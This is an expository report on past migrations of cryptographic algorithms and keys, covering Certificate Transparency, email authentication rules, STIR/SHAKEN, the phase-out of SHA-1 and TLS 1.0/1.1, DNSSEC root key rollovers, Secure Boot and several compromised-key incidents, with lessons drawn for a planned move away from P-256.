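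The people who did hit an error often behaved unsafely. They clicked through 49% of these warnings, compared with 28% of certificate warnings in general. Many users of Chrome's help forum disabled their antivirus software or tried other useless remedies, and some switched to another browser. An earlier Chrome bug that blocked correctly logged sites prompted many of the posts, but they still show the risk a browser maker takes by being strict before its competitors.

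Stark and colleagues attribute the low breakage partly to the small number of companies that had to act. A CA could add receipts to every certificate it issued, and its customers didn't need to know that the logs existed. Public key pinning, a rival safeguard, required each website owner to list the keys that browsers should accept. Owners found it difficult and risky, few used it, and Chrome dropped it.

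Google also limited the damage by exempting existing certificates. In a migration, an attacker who can forge a CA's signature could exploit such an exemption by backdating forged certificates to before the cut-off, unless verifiers also required proof of the issue date.

Chrome verifies the log's signature on the receipt, but this doesn't confirm that the certificate was published, because the receipt is only a promise to publish it. When Stark and colleagues wrote, few people were checking whether logs published certificates as promised, although in 2017 an outside researcher's software detected one log publishing two inconsistent versions of its contents.

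### Rules from the largest mailboxes

Email has several layers of authentication. SPF lists the computers that may send mail for a domain (the part of an address after the @). DKIM adds a digital signature, which receivers check with a public key in the domain's DNS records. DMARC lets the domain's owner publish a policy asking receivers to refuse messages that fail both checks ("reject"), put them in the spam folder ("quarantine") or do nothing ("none"). This policy is the announcement that the picture agency lacked, since receivers can look up which domain owners want unauthenticated mail refused.

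The email authentication standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC existed for years without becoming universal. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would have to use all three from February 2024. Google defined a bulk sender as one that sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. The domain in the visible sender address also had to match one authenticated by SPF or DKIM. Gmail first delayed some of the mail that broke the rules, then started rejecting some of it in April. By Google's count, unauthenticated messages sent to Gmail users fell by 65% in 2024.

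Senders and their mailing companies paid for the changes. They had little choice, because a shop cannot persuade its customers to leave Gmail. Email providers took less risk than a browser maker does, since few people switch providers over a missing newsletter.

Gmail checks the signatures, but much DMARC adoption is a formality. Google and Yahoo accept a policy of "none", and many domain owners have gone no further. They get reports about forged mail but don't ask mail providers to stop it. They have good reason to be cautious, because a stricter policy can block legitimate mail. For example, a mailing list that adds a footer to a message breaks its DKIM signature.

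A receiver's rule can also permit cryptography that is too weak. When the rules took effect, Google required DKIM keys of only 1,024 bits, although it recommended 2,048. Google persuaded millions of senders to sign, and it could have used the same rule to make them replace their short keys. A consortium that sets conditions for signers should include a list of acceptable algorithms from the start and a date for reviewing it.

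### A legal mandate for telephone calls

Telephone callers can easily fake the number that appears on the recipient's screen. With STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company signs a small token containing the caller's and recipient's numbers, the time and one of three levels of attestation. Level A means the company knows the customer and has established their right to use the number. Level B means it knows the customer but not whether they may use the number. Level C means it knows only where the call entered its network. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and may use the result to label or block the call.

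Congress passed the TRACED Act in December 2019, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large phone companies to sign calls on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021. Many smaller companies got up to two more years. The companies paid for the signing, and the law barred them from adding a separate charge for it to consumers' bills.

The mandate did not require authentication on older, non-internet telephone networks. Their equipment cannot carry the field that holds the token, so a single old link in the middle of the route removes it. This is one reason so many calls still arrive unsigned years after the deadline. Phone companies cannot treat an unsigned call as fraudulent, because it may be a legitimate call that crossed an old network. In April 2025 the FCC proposed requiring authentication on these networks.

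Many signed calls were still unwanted. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The calls displayed a local political figure's number without her permission. Lingo Telecom, the company that put them on the network, had signed them at level A, relying on its customer's assurances. The signatures were valid but falsely attested that the caller had the right to use the number. Lingo later agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully.

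Robocalls stayed at roughly 50 billion a year between 2021 and 2024, although this figure includes lawful ones such as appointment reminders. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half in the same period. Signatures may have helped by making it easier to trace callers, but better blocking software and prosecutions could also explain the fall.

The FCC's strongest sanction, which doesn't depend on signatures, is to remove a phone company from the federal database where companies must register their plans against robocalls. Other companies must then refuse traffic directly from it. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies. A mandate can make companies sign within a few years, but keeping level A attestations honest requires someone to punish false ones.

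STIR/SHAKEN will soon need a migration of its own, because its tokens use ECDSA with P-256, the curve under suspicion since this month's disclosures.

### Discounts for signed names

A small subsidy can lead to wide adoption, as it did with DNSSEC in Sweden and the Netherlands. The registries for .se and .nl gave registrars, the companies that sell names to the public, a discount for each signed name. The Dutch discount was about €0.28 a year, which would hardly persuade the owner of a single website, but a registrar with 500,000 names could save €140,000 a year, enough to pay an engineer to automate the signing. By 2017, about half of all .se and .nl names had signatures. The .com registry had no comparable discount, and even now only about 4% of .com names have signatures.

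The comparison with .com probably overstates the effect of the discount, because there were other differences. In both countries, a few large companies sold domain names and also ran the servers that publish their records, so they could sign in bulk. The Dutch government also pushed public bodies to adopt DNSSEC.

Paying for signatures also attracted some low-quality ones. Operators who signed in bulk often used short keys and seldom replaced them. A registry can prevent this by paying only for names that pass a test, and the Dutch registry later added such conditions.

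Lookup services that validate DNSSEC refuse to answer if a name's signatures are wrong. They can also tell whether a name should have signatures, because the level above it publishes a signed record of this. But roughly two thirds of internet users rely on services that do not validate, and validating services still accept names that were never signed. Ozment and Schechter expected subsidies, partial mandates and bundling to bring DNSSEC into widespread use. Twenty years later, it is widely used in some countries but not in .com, the largest domain.

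### The power of a gatekeeper

Changes came fastest where a few companies could cause problems for anyone who didn't comply, and those companies answer mainly to their shareholders. When Chrome began to require log receipts, at least one had to come from a log run by Google. Google also operates a CA, so this rule meant that competing CAs could not sell a fully working certificate without using a Google service. Chrome dropped the rule in 2022 and now requires receipts from different operators, none of which has to be Google.

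Concentration is also a technical risk. Stark and colleagues calculated that if Chrome had stopped trusting one Google log and one Symantec log in February 2018, 458 of the 10,000 most popular sites would have needed new certificates or receipts.

Chrome is going to reject CAs' P-256 keys, and Google plans to show a full-page warning on every affected site. This also shows how much power one company has. The decision may well be right, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning, and website owners have nowhere to appeal.

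Competition only partly restrains a gatekeeper. A browser that blocks too many sites loses users, which discourages both reckless and necessary blocking. Competition also doesn't stop a company from writing rules that favour its own services. Regulators are more accountable, but the FCC took years to extend its rules to smaller companies and still hasn't closed the gap on older networks.

A consortium can use a gatekeeper's influence while limiting it. It can publish the conditions for refusing old signatures before anyone knows whom they will hurt, require at least two independent operators for any shared service, and let signers appeal to someone other than the largest verifier. If no verifier is large enough to refuse first, several can agree to start refusing on the same date. In the example, each picture agency would still lose the photographers who never sign, but the other photographers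 could no longer take their unsigned pictures to a competitor, and most would find it cheaper to spend the $1,000.

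## Switching off the old algorithm

Forgers can keep using an old algorithm until verifiers refuse it, even if every signer has switched to a new one. Browser makers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in early 2017 after years of public argument, so the mistakes are well documented.

### How browsers stopped accepting SHA-1

In 2005 the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues showed that finding a SHA-1 collision would take about 2^69 steps, roughly 2,000 times fewer than the expected 2^80. Little changed on the web for eight years. According to Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014), the CA/Browser Forum, which sets the rules for web certificates, recommended in 2011 that certificate authorities (CAs) move away from SHA-1 as soon as possible, but it set no date.

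Trustwave's *SHA-1 Versus SHA-2* describes a deadlock between browsers and websites. Browsers couldn't usefully warn about SHA-1 while most sites used it, because users would see the warning everywhere and ignore it. Sites had little reason to change while browsers accepted their SHA-1 certificates.

Microsoft ended the deadlock in November 2013 by setting dates. CAs had to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates by 1 January 2016, and Windows would stop accepting the remaining SHA-1 website certificates from 1 January 2017. PKI Consortium's *SHA-1 Deprecation, On to SHA-2* adds that Microsoft planned to review the dates in July 2015, considering among other things whether SHA-1 still resisted pre-image attacks.

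A pre-image attack finds an input that matches a given digest, such as one a CA has already signed. Nobody has come close to doing this for SHA-1. A collision attack is much easier, but the attacker must prepare both inputs and then get a CA to sign one of them. Once CAs stop signing with SHA-1, collisions can't produce new forged certificates, so browsers could safely keep accepting existing SHA-1 certificates for another year.

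That one-year grace period would be unsafe if the signature algorithm were broken, because attackers could backdate their forgeries. Chrome will refuse P-256 keys with no exception for older certificates, according to KIberblick's *Chrome sperrt ab März Zertifikate mit P-256-CA* (2026).

Google increased the pressure in September 2014 with three rounds of warnings. Their severity depended on when the site's certificate expired.

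| Certificate expires | Chrome 39 (Nov 2014) | Chrome 40 | Chrome 41 (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May 2016 | no warning | no warning | yellow triangle |
| June to December 2016 | no warning | yellow triangle | yellow triangle |
| 2017 or later | yellow triangle | no lock, as on an unencrypted page | red cross |

The scheme put the most pressure on owners whose certificates would outlast the deadline. A reader's comment under Google's *Gradually sunsetting SHA-1* (2014) describes a group of universities whose CA issued three-year certificates and still used SHA-1 in its own chain. The universities would have to replace their recent certificates with one-year ones to avoid the red cross, then replace them all again once the CA had fixed its chain.

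Chrome's new policy affected more than 80% of websites, according to Cloudflare (2014). The next table shows the decline. Italics mark commonly cited figures that a planner should check against the original reports.

| Stage | Still using SHA-1 |
|---|---|
| After Microsoft's announcement (February 2014) | 98% of web certificates |
| Chrome's first warnings (November 2014) | over 80% of websites |
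| Shortly before CAs stopped issuing (October 2015) | *about a million certificates* |
| After CAs stopped issuing (May 2016) | *3.5% of secure connections in Firefox* |
| Shortly before refusal (October 2016) | *0.8% of secure connections in Firefox* |

The rows measure different things, and busy sites probably moved early, which would make the share of connections using SHA-1 fall faster than the share of sites. Even so, most users dropped SHA-1 within about two years of the first warnings, after almost nine years in which hardly any had.

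Mozilla first tried to reject SHA-1 certificates at the start of 2016, when Firefox stopped accepting any issued after 1 January. Some antivirus programs and company filters inspect secure traffic by replacing each site's certificate with their own, and some still signed these replacements with SHA-1. Users of those products couldn't open any secure site, and Mozilla withdrew the change within days. It might have foreseen the problem, since the Chromium Blog had reported in 2014 that disabling MD5 in Chrome had broken filtering software in schools and businesses.

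Google had committed to ending SHA-1 support by 1 January 2017, as VentureBeat's *Google will drop SHA-1 encryption from Chrome by January 1, 2017* reported. Chrome 56 dropped it at the end of that month. On 23 February, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. Firefox finished phasing out SHA-1 the next day. Microsoft had announced a date first, but its browsers accepted SHA-1 until May.

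### Exceptions for payment terminals and old phones

In February 2016 the payment company Worldpay asked for nine new SHA-1 certificates. It had been moving to SHA-256 but had overlooked part of its network, and without the certificates more than 10,000 payment terminals would stop working, according to *Proposed limited exception to SHA-1 issuance* (Markham, 2016). The rule against issuing them was made to protect web users, but it also covered the servers the terminals connected to because, Mozilla explained, those servers used certificates from CAs that browsers trusted.

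Mozilla agreed to exempt outdated payment terminals from the SHA-1 certificate ban, on condition that the certificates lasted no more than 90 days and appeared in transparency logs, according to G5 Cyber Security's *Outdated payment terminals exempted by Mozilla from SHA-1 certificate ban*. SC Magazine's *Mozilla allows SHA1 exception to maintain 10K payment terminals* reported fears that other companies would ask for exemptions too. At least two companies, the payment processors TSYS and First Data, did.

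First Data had upgraded its own systems, but other companies made, sold and maintained most of the terminals that connected to them. In *SHA-1 exception request*, Markham (2016) asked whether First Data had any policy on which roots (the trust anchors at the top of certificate chains) and algorithms those terminals must support. Such companies could use an old root that the terminals still accepted but browsers had removed, because a CA could keep issuing SHA-1 certificates under it without endangering web users. But First Data didn't know which roots each terminal had. It explained in the CA/Browser Forum's *SHA-1 exception request* (2016) that it received a 16-digit application number with every payment but couldn't match the number to a list of roots.

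First Data wanted certificates that lasted until March 2017, but Mozilla allowed them only until the end of 2016. Mozilla accepted that a shorter life might not make issuing the certificates any safer, but said it would reduce their continued use and be fairer to companies that had upgraded on time (CA/Browser Forum thread). Symantec, First Data's CA, objected that TSYS had until 9 February and that First Data's affected community was five times as large as TSYS's.

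First Data told the CA/Browser Forum that it planned to begin "Short Burst" upgrades in October 2016. It would switch its servers to SHA-256 for short periods at varying times of day, so that terminals that weren't ready would fail and their owners would notice. This was a good idea, but it came nine months after CAs had stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates. Earlier trials might have made First Data's exception to that deadline unnecessary. Symantec's Dean Coclin denied that the exceptions were a failure, since they kept merchants' payments working (CA/Browser Forum). They also left the deadline unchanged for everyone else.

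Phones were a larger problem. In December 2015 Facebook and Cloudflare proposed that CAs keep issuing SHA-1 certificates to sites that would show them only to browsers that couldn't check SHA-256. Facebook estimated that 3% to 7% of browsers couldn't, and many of these ran on old phones in poorer countries. The CA/Browser Forum didn't adopt the proposal, but during 2016 sites could do much the same with SHA-1 certificates bought before the cut-off.

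### Where SHA-1 remained

The 2017 refusals covered certificates from public CAs. Chrome had a setting that let companies keep accepting SHA-1 from their own private CAs until 2019, and some business software supported it for much longer. Pega, which sells business process software, ended its support only after 31 October 2026. Trustwave had warned that many products don't document which algorithms they use internally, so an owner may not know there is anything to replace.

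Under a 2013 policy, Microsoft ended support for SHA-1 code-signing certificates without time-stamps after 1 January 2016. Windows 7 still needed SHA-1 for its own updates until 2019. That year, Microsoft first delivered the code for checking SHA-256 signatures and then stopped signing updates with SHA-1. In the reverse order, computers would have been unable to verify the update containing that code.

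Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to their code, is still moving from SHA-1 to SHA-256. It names every stored file and every saved change by its digest, normally computed with SHA-1. When a programmer signs a change, the signature covers these digests, so a collision could let an attacker swap a file without invalidating the signature. After the 2017 collision, Git's developers adopted a version of SHA-1 that detects inputs made by known collision methods. Git 3.0 is due to make SHA-256 the default. In *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake*, Chacon (2026) expects the change to be enormously expensive and of no value. The detection code makes the switch less urgent, but it may miss a new kind of attack.

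GitHub (2026), the largest host of Git projects, planned to stop using SHA-1 in its HTTPS connections on 15 September 2026, after an 18-hour trial shutdown on 14 July. It told users they could test their browsers on github.dev, a related site where it had already disabled SHA-1. The US federal government will stop buying cryptographic products that still use SHA-1 after the end of 2030, the last date in its schedule.

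### The removal of TLS 1.0 and 1.1

Browser makers coordinated better when they removed TLS 1.0 and 1.1. In October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced together that their browsers would drop both in early 2020, so users who hit an error would gain little by switching browsers. The companies reported that between about 0.4% and 1.2% of connections still used the old versions, depending on the browser.

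Firefox dropped TLS 1.0 and 1.1 on 10 March 2020, but Mozilla soon restored them because some government sites with information about COVID-19 still needed them. Google and Microsoft postponed their own removals. Firefox dropped the old versions again at the end of June, and Chrome followed in July. The share of connections still using the old versions had been a poor guide to readiness because it counted a connection to a health ministry the same as one to an abandoned shop.

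GitHub had removed the same versions two years earlier. Its *Discontinue support for weak cryptographic standards* gave a year's notice in February 2017, when about 95% of GitHub's HTTPS connections already used newer versions. GitHub promised quarterly reminders and planned to contact popular projects that it knew were incompatible. But many of the remaining connections came from unattended programs. SecurityWeek's list of incompatible software includes the versions of Git shipped with older releases of Red Hat's operating system, and Java software older than version 8.

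The owner of such a program would not see a blog post or a warning icon. GitHub therefore disabled the old versions for one hour on 8 February 2018, restored them, and gave owners two weeks to fix whatever had failed (GitHub's *Weak cryptographic standards removal notice* (2018)). It removed the old versions permanently on 22 February.

### A procedure for the shutdown

These cases suggest seven steps. The readings in the last column are judgements, since no standard sets them.

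| Step | What goes wrong without it | Reading that shows readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Measure use | Forgotten systems miss the deadline, as Worldpay's did | Staff can name the owners behind nearly all remaining use, including every essential service |
| Announce a date jointly | The first verifier to refuse loses users to the others | Verifiers that handle nearly all checks have committed to the same date |
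| Stop new issuance | Renewals keep restarting the clock | No new certificates under the old algorithm, and the last existing one expires before the refusal |
| Warn in stages | Owners first learn of the change on the last day | Use falls after each warning, then levels off |
| Run short trial shutdowns | Unattended systems carry on until the final date | Failures shrink from one trial to the next, and no essential service fails |
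| Refuse | An attacker can still use the old algorithm | Every supported verifier rejects a test file signed with it |
| Grant narrow exceptions that expire | An essential service breaks, or the date slips for everyone | Each exception has a named owner and an end date, and the number is falling |

Measuring an algorithm's use can mean examining the certificates themselves. The database in which CAs disclose their certificates to browsers doesn't list key types, so before writing about Chrome's P-256 deadline, Hurst downloaded the CA certificates and checked them. He found 340 with P-256 keys, belonging to eight of the 43 companies in Chrome's programme. He then used transparency logs to count the website certificates issued under those 340. Three companies accounted for nearly all of these, and a single issuing key at Google's own CA accounted for 65%, so contacting a few companies can reach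 most of the people who have to act.

The P-256 dates are less well coordinated than those for TLS. According to KIberblick, Microsoft will stop trusting P-256 roots in Windows on 23 February 2027, three weeks before Chrome's deadline, while Mozilla wants to talk to the affected CAs before setting a date. Anyone who has to serve all three will have to meet the earliest date.

Here too, P-256 CAs need to stop issuing certificates. Over 99% of the affected certificates will expire before Chrome's deadline, but many servers renew automatically, and KIberblick warns that the new certificate may come from the same P-256 CA. Each CA needs a replacement chain before it can stop using the old one. According to Hurst, DigiCert already has 53 intermediate CA certificates on larger curves, while Google's CA has none.

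Trial shutdowns can also reveal people who have no way to upgrade. When GitHub ran one in 2022 for SHA-1 signatures made with users' login keys, a user complained in GitHub Community's *How long will the temporary brownout last?* that the platform they depended on didn't support the replacement. That user needed a different platform or a temporary exception, and another warning wouldn't have helped.

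### Finding the owners of half a million failures

Suppose the verifiers of a file-signing scheme make 100 million checks a day, and 0.5% of them still depend on the old algorithm. Refusing it would cause

100,000,000 × 0.005 = 500,000

failed checks a day. This could mean half a million people who each lose one file, or five busy servers that make 100,000 checks each. The percentage alone can't distinguish the two.

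The scheme's operators can find out who still relies on the old algorithm by recording every check that uses it, along with the signer's certificate, the CA that issued it, the version of the verifying software and the account or company running it. At 500 bytes a record, 500,000 checks a day take up 250 megabytes, so there is no need to sample. If a file has both an old and a new signature and the verifier used the old one, the verifier needs the upgrade. If the file has only the old signature, the signer needs it. The operators need to count files made before the migration separately, because their signers may no longer exist.

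Suppose three signing services cause 400,000 of the failures, two hundred smaller signers cause 75,000, and the records don't identify the source of the other 25,000. Staff can telephone the three services and write to the two hundred signers. Once both groups have moved to the new algorithm, only the 25,000 unidentified failures remain, or 0.025% of all checks. Trial shutdowns are the best way to find the people behind them, and the error message shown during a trial should give the reason and a contact address.

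A one-hour trial would cause about 21,000 failures at the original rate, or more if programs retry. It would catch only one in 24 of the programs that run once a day at a fixed time. Ten such trials at random hours would catch about 35%, and one 18-hour trial would catch 75%. All of these trials would probably miss a monthly billing job. The operators should therefore start with a one-hour trial to limit the damage, and later run full-day trials, including one at the end of a month.

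Verifiers that work offline or don't report their checks are missing from the 100 million. For those, the operators have to rely on sales figures, surveys and complaints during trials.

### Whether to wait for old devices

CAs complained in 2014 that Google was moving too fast. Their trade group, the CA Security Council, cited estimates by Jesse Walker that a SHA-1 collision would cost $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018, and suggested that no attack would be practical until 2018. *Why Google is Hurrying the Web to Kill SHA-1* called that stance "absolutely cartoonish" and accused the CAs of rationalising.

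The public SHA-1 collision came in February 2017, a year earlier than the CAs had suggested and only weeks after Chrome's refusal. In the CAs' defense, the collision produced two PDF files, not a forged certificate. Forging a certificate requires a harder type of collision, in which the attacker chooses two different beginnings, and researchers first published one for SHA-1 in January 2020. But attackers can keep their methods secret, and the makers of Flame forged their certificate with an MD5 collision method that academic researchers hadn't seen before.

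Those who wanted to delay the cut-off had firmer numbers. Cloudflare estimated in 2015 that ending support for SHA-1 would shut some 37 million people out of encrypted sites. Many of them could not afford a new phone, and the change mainly protected other people. A site that wanted to keep these users might have had to offer an unencrypted version, which is easier to attack than one using SHA-1.

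Much of this conflict disappears if modern verifiers reject the old algorithm first. While modern browsers still accept SHA-1, issuing SHA-1 certificates for old phones puts everyone at risk, because an attacker can show a forged certificate to any browser. Once modern browsers reject SHA-1, only the old phones are at risk, and their users may reasonably prefer a weak signature to none. Facebook and Cloudflare's proposal would therefore have been much safer in 2017 than in 2016. Payment terminals are harder because cardholders bear the risk but can't choose which terminal a shop uses.

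The balance also depends on which signatures old devices can check. Chrome's refusal of P-256 should exclude few people, since browsers can already check the replacements. A later refusal of RSA and every elliptic curve would be closer to the SHA-1 case, because many devices sold today can't check ML-DSA signatures. Their makers can prevent most of the exclusion by adding ML-DSA support now, while the devices still receive updates. Speed also matters more this time. KIberblick quotes Mozilla's warning that at least one widely used public-key system may be "within reach of well-resourced state actors".

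## Replacing root keys and recovering from compromised ones

A root key may need replacing even when its algorithm is sound. An owner who plans the change has years to get the new key to every verifier. After a theft or the discovery of a flaw, the owner may have only days, and verifiers also have to stop trusting the old key.

### The first change of the DNSSEC root key

DNSSEC has one trust anchor, the root key, and the chain of trust for every signed name starts there. If a resolver (a DNS lookup service) validates DNSSEC but lacks the current root key, websites won't load for its users.

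ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's names, put the first root key into use in 2010 and planned to replace it in October 2017. It relied mainly on an automatic procedure:

1. ICANN publishes the new key beside the old one and signs the pair with the old key.
2. A resolver that sees the new key starts a 30-day timer. If the key is still there, correctly signed, throughout the 30 days, the resolver adds it to its trust anchors.
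3. ICANN starts signing with the new key.
4. ICANN publishes the old key with a mark that revokes it, and after another 30 days resolvers delete it.

The timer stops a thief who has the old key from immediately installing a new one. But *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) reports that the procedure had never had a real test, and that planners feared that in the worst case up to 13% of internet users would be unable to look up names.

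ICANN also had little idea which resolvers had added the new key. A feature recently added to resolver software reported which root keys each resolver trusted, but the person who came up with it thought it had probably arrived too late to affect the 2017 change (CircleID, 2017). By September 2017, about 1,300 addresses a day were sending these reports to two of the root servers. After the 30 days had passed, about 8% of those addresses still trusted only the old key, and the share wasn't shrinking. ICANN postponed the change on 27 September, two weeks before the planned date.

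The share of addresses reporting only the old root key then rose. Müller and colleagues examined other lookups from these addresses and found that many were for the domain of one VPN provider (a company whose app routes a user's traffic through its own servers). The app contained a small resolver and a file with only the old root key. Each phone or laptop running it counted as much toward the share as a resolver with a million users. The provider released corrected versions, and by mid-2018 the share had fallen back to about 8%.

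ICANN then went ahead, although the figure was still the 8% that had stopped it a year earlier. It now estimated that this 8% represented few people. A year was a long delay for that estimate, but ICANN couldn't have made it from the reports alone.

The change took place on 11 October 2018. Resolvers may store the root's keys for 48 hours, so failures appeared gradually. Of the 35,719 resolvers that Müller and colleagues observed, 970 (2.7%) began to fail validation at some point and another 747 (2.1%) stopped validating. Among the resolvers whose problems the researchers could link to the new key, operators fixed about 60% within an hour. The Irish internet provider Eir had a public outage, very probably because of the key change. ICANN judged the disruption minimal and said that nothing had approached the threshold the community had set beforehand for reversing the change.

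The largest problem came three months later, and nobody had predicted it. Two of the root servers had received about 15 million requests a day for the root's keys before the change, and they received 75 million after it. When ICANN revoked the old key in January 2019, the number passed 200 million within a day, and by March it exceeded a billion, or 7% of the two servers' traffic. Old resolver software that lacked the new key kept repeating the request. One source was a class exercise that a university had left running. The excess requests stopped when ICANN removed the revoked key from the root.

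The old key also reappeared after it was revoked, because some software still shipped with both keys and computers installed after February 2019 had missed the revocation. By the end of July 2019, almost 39% of the reporting resolvers listed the old key again. This did little harm because ICANN was by then destroying its copies of the key. If the key had been stolen, every new installation that included it would have accepted the thief's signatures.

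### The second change, in October 2026

ICANN intended to change the DNS root key every three years, but took eight. During the pandemic, the community representatives who attend its key ceremonies couldn't travel, according to slides from NOG.fi. In 2023 ICANN generated a new key but abandoned it because the manufacturer was ending support for the hardware that protected it (Wessels and Arends, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, 2026). A long-lived root key needs either hardware that will last as long as the key or a tested way to move the key to new hardware.

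The rollout of the next key went better. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives its publication date as 11 January 2025, 21 months before its first use, whereas the original plan for 2017 had allowed three months. Most resolvers trusted the new key from February 2025, so for most of those 21 months ICANN had a spare that it could have switched to early in an emergency. Wessels and Arends found that more than 95% of the reporting resolvers had the key after about 500 days.

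ICANN switched to the new root key on 11 October 2026. Four days later it announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports that some systems had been affected, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes isolated failures, including an administrator's report that mail had stopped moving on servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system.

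One reason SANOG's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) gives for changing root keys regularly is that planned maintenance is safer than emergency replacement. Regular changes also expose equipment that nobody is maintaining. Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, found that a one-year-old ASUS router with firmware from 31 August still trusted only the old root key. Reddit's main page loaded, but its images didn't, because they come from other domain names. The router's lookup program relies on software updates for new root keys, and ASUS hadn't included the new one, although volunteers who maintain an alternative firmware had added it in February. This was one router with DNSSEC checking switched on, which may not be the factory setting, so it is weak evidence of how many people lost service.

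The old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027. Last time, the flood of requests grew fastest at this stage. ICANN then plans to change the root's algorithm. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules the next key to be generated on 30 April 2027, and Domain Brief reports that it will use ECDSA and that the present RSA key will retire in 2029. The twelve responses to ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026), which predate this month's disclosures, ranged from broad support to technical concerns. Most DNSSEC names that use ECDSA use P-256, and it would be odd to move the root to that curve just as Chrome drops it.

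A signer's mistake can also make a routine key replacement fail. In May 2026 the German registry, DENIC, replaced a key for .de but published only one of the three keys that its three signing devices were using, so resolvers couldn't verify two thirds of the signatures. Patch Day Alert's *The .de outage was a TLD postmortem, not a patch you missed* adds that DENIC's monitoring had raised alerts, but staff didn't handle them correctly. Checking a sample signature from each device against the published key would have caught the mistake.

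### Secure Boot, where a missed update makes no noise

Most PCs sold since 2012 use Secure Boot, which checks the signatures on programs that run before the operating system loads. The PC's firmware stores a list of accepted signers, a list of forbidden programs and signers, a key that can authorise changes to these lists, and a platform key that belongs to the manufacturer. On nearly every PC, Microsoft certificates from 2011 are used both to authorise changes to the lists and as accepted signers. These certificates began to expire in June 2026, and the one used to verify Windows' own startup program expired that October.

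No single company could replace the certificates. Microsoft issued new ones in 2023, but each manufacturer had to use its platform key to approve Microsoft's new list-changing key. Windows Update then had to deliver the certificates to each PC, followed by a startup program signed under them. Some PCs needed new firmware before they would accept the change. Companies that control their own updates had to start the process themselves, and unsupported copies of Windows 10 don't receive the new certificates.

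A PC that missed all this still starts, because its firmware doesn't enforce the expiry date on the startup program. It also still gets ordinary Windows updates. But it can't receive new protection for the startup stage, such as additions to the forbidden list signed with Microsoft's new key, and its owner probably won't notice.

DNSSEC verifiers that aren't ready for a new root key stop working, and their operators fix them quickly, whereas unprepared Secure Boot PCs keep running but some stay exposed indefinitely. The Secure Boot migration also postpones the hardest stage, revoking trust in the 2011 certificate. BlackLotus, malware that researchers described in 2023, got past Secure Boot by using an old, flawed Windows startup program whose signature was still valid. Revoking the certificate would block such programs, but it would also stop any PC that still starts with a program signed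 under it.

### Estonia's identity cards

The remaining cases were unplanned. In the table, italics mark commonly cited figures that a planner should check against the original reports.

| Case | Affected | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian cards (2017) | *about 760,000 cards* | *65 days from private notice to suspension* | *about 490,000 cards renewed by the end of March 2018* |
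| Heartbleed (2014) | *about half a million website certificates* | no deadline | *under 27% reissued and under 13% revoked after three weeks* |
| DigiCert (2024) | *83,267 certificates, 6,807 customers* | *24 hours, or up to five days for some* | exceptions for critical services, and one court order |
| Nikon (2025) | all certificates loaded onto cameras since launch | revoked the month after launch | common checking tools still accepted the signatures |

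Estonians use their identity cards to log in to banks and public services and to sign documents. On 30 August 2017, researchers in the Czech Republic warned the government about the cards' chips, made by the German company Infineon. A sound chip chooses the two primes of an RSA key at random. These chips chose only primes of the form

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is a fixed product of small primes. M is so large that few values remain for k and a, and an attacker can search them with the help of known mathematical shortcuts. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would cost $20,000 to $40,000. The attacker needed only the public key, and Estonia published those in a directory.

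The government told the public about the flaw on 5 September and closed the directory. It left the cards active because people relied on them for things like prescriptions and it had no replacement ready. The chips also supported elliptic curves, which the flaw didn't affect. Engineers wrote an update that gave each card new elliptic-curve keys, and owners could install it at home or at a police office. Without the second algorithm, the country would have had to print several hundred thousand new cards.

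Remote renewal opened to everyone at the end of October, but the service was overloaded and many attempts failed. The government suspended the remaining certificates on the night of 3 November, and for a few days it limited renewal to some 35,000 people, such as doctors, who needed the card for work. Spread evenly over the 65 days, 760,000 renewals would come to fewer than 500 an hour, but if a quarter of the owners tried on the same day, the service would have to handle about 8,000 an hour.

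Two choices limited the damage. The government suspended certificates before revoking them, so owners could still restore their cards until the end of March. Many Estonians also had Mobile-ID, a separate credential in the phone's SIM card, which kept working throughout.

### Heartbleed and the DigiCert revocation

Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used cryptographic library OpenSSL, became public on 7 April 2014. It let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which might include the private key. Estonia's government could reach every card owner, but each website's owner had to recover from Heartbleed alone. A full recovery meant installing the fix, getting a certificate for a new key, and revoking the old certificate.

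Researchers led by Liang Zhang of Northeastern University tracked the vulnerable certificates of popular sites. Three weeks later, over 73% had no replacement and over 87% remained unrevoked. Revocations dropped sharply at weekends, even in the first days. Some owners obtained a new certificate for the same key, which gave no protection if the key had been stolen. Installing the fix removed the visible problem, while replacing and revoking certificates had no visible benefit.

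When Cloudflare revoked and replaced its customers' certificates after Heartbleed, its CA's revocation list grew from about 22 kilobytes to nearly 5 megabytes, and browsers worldwide had to download it. Revocation checks also tend to fail when they are most needed. Many browsers accept a certificate if the revocation service doesn't answer, and an attacker who can intercept a connection to impersonate a site can usually block that answer too.

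DigiCert's customers had less time to respond, though the problem was less worrying. In July 2024 DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, discovered that it had been leaving an underscore out of one of its domain checks since 2019. In this check, a customer shows control of a domain by publishing a random value as a name under it. The underscore ensures that the name can't belong to an ordinary user of a service that gives out names under its own domain. Nobody had shown that a certificate had gone to the wrong party, but industry rules required DigiCert to revoke all the affected certificates within 24 hours.

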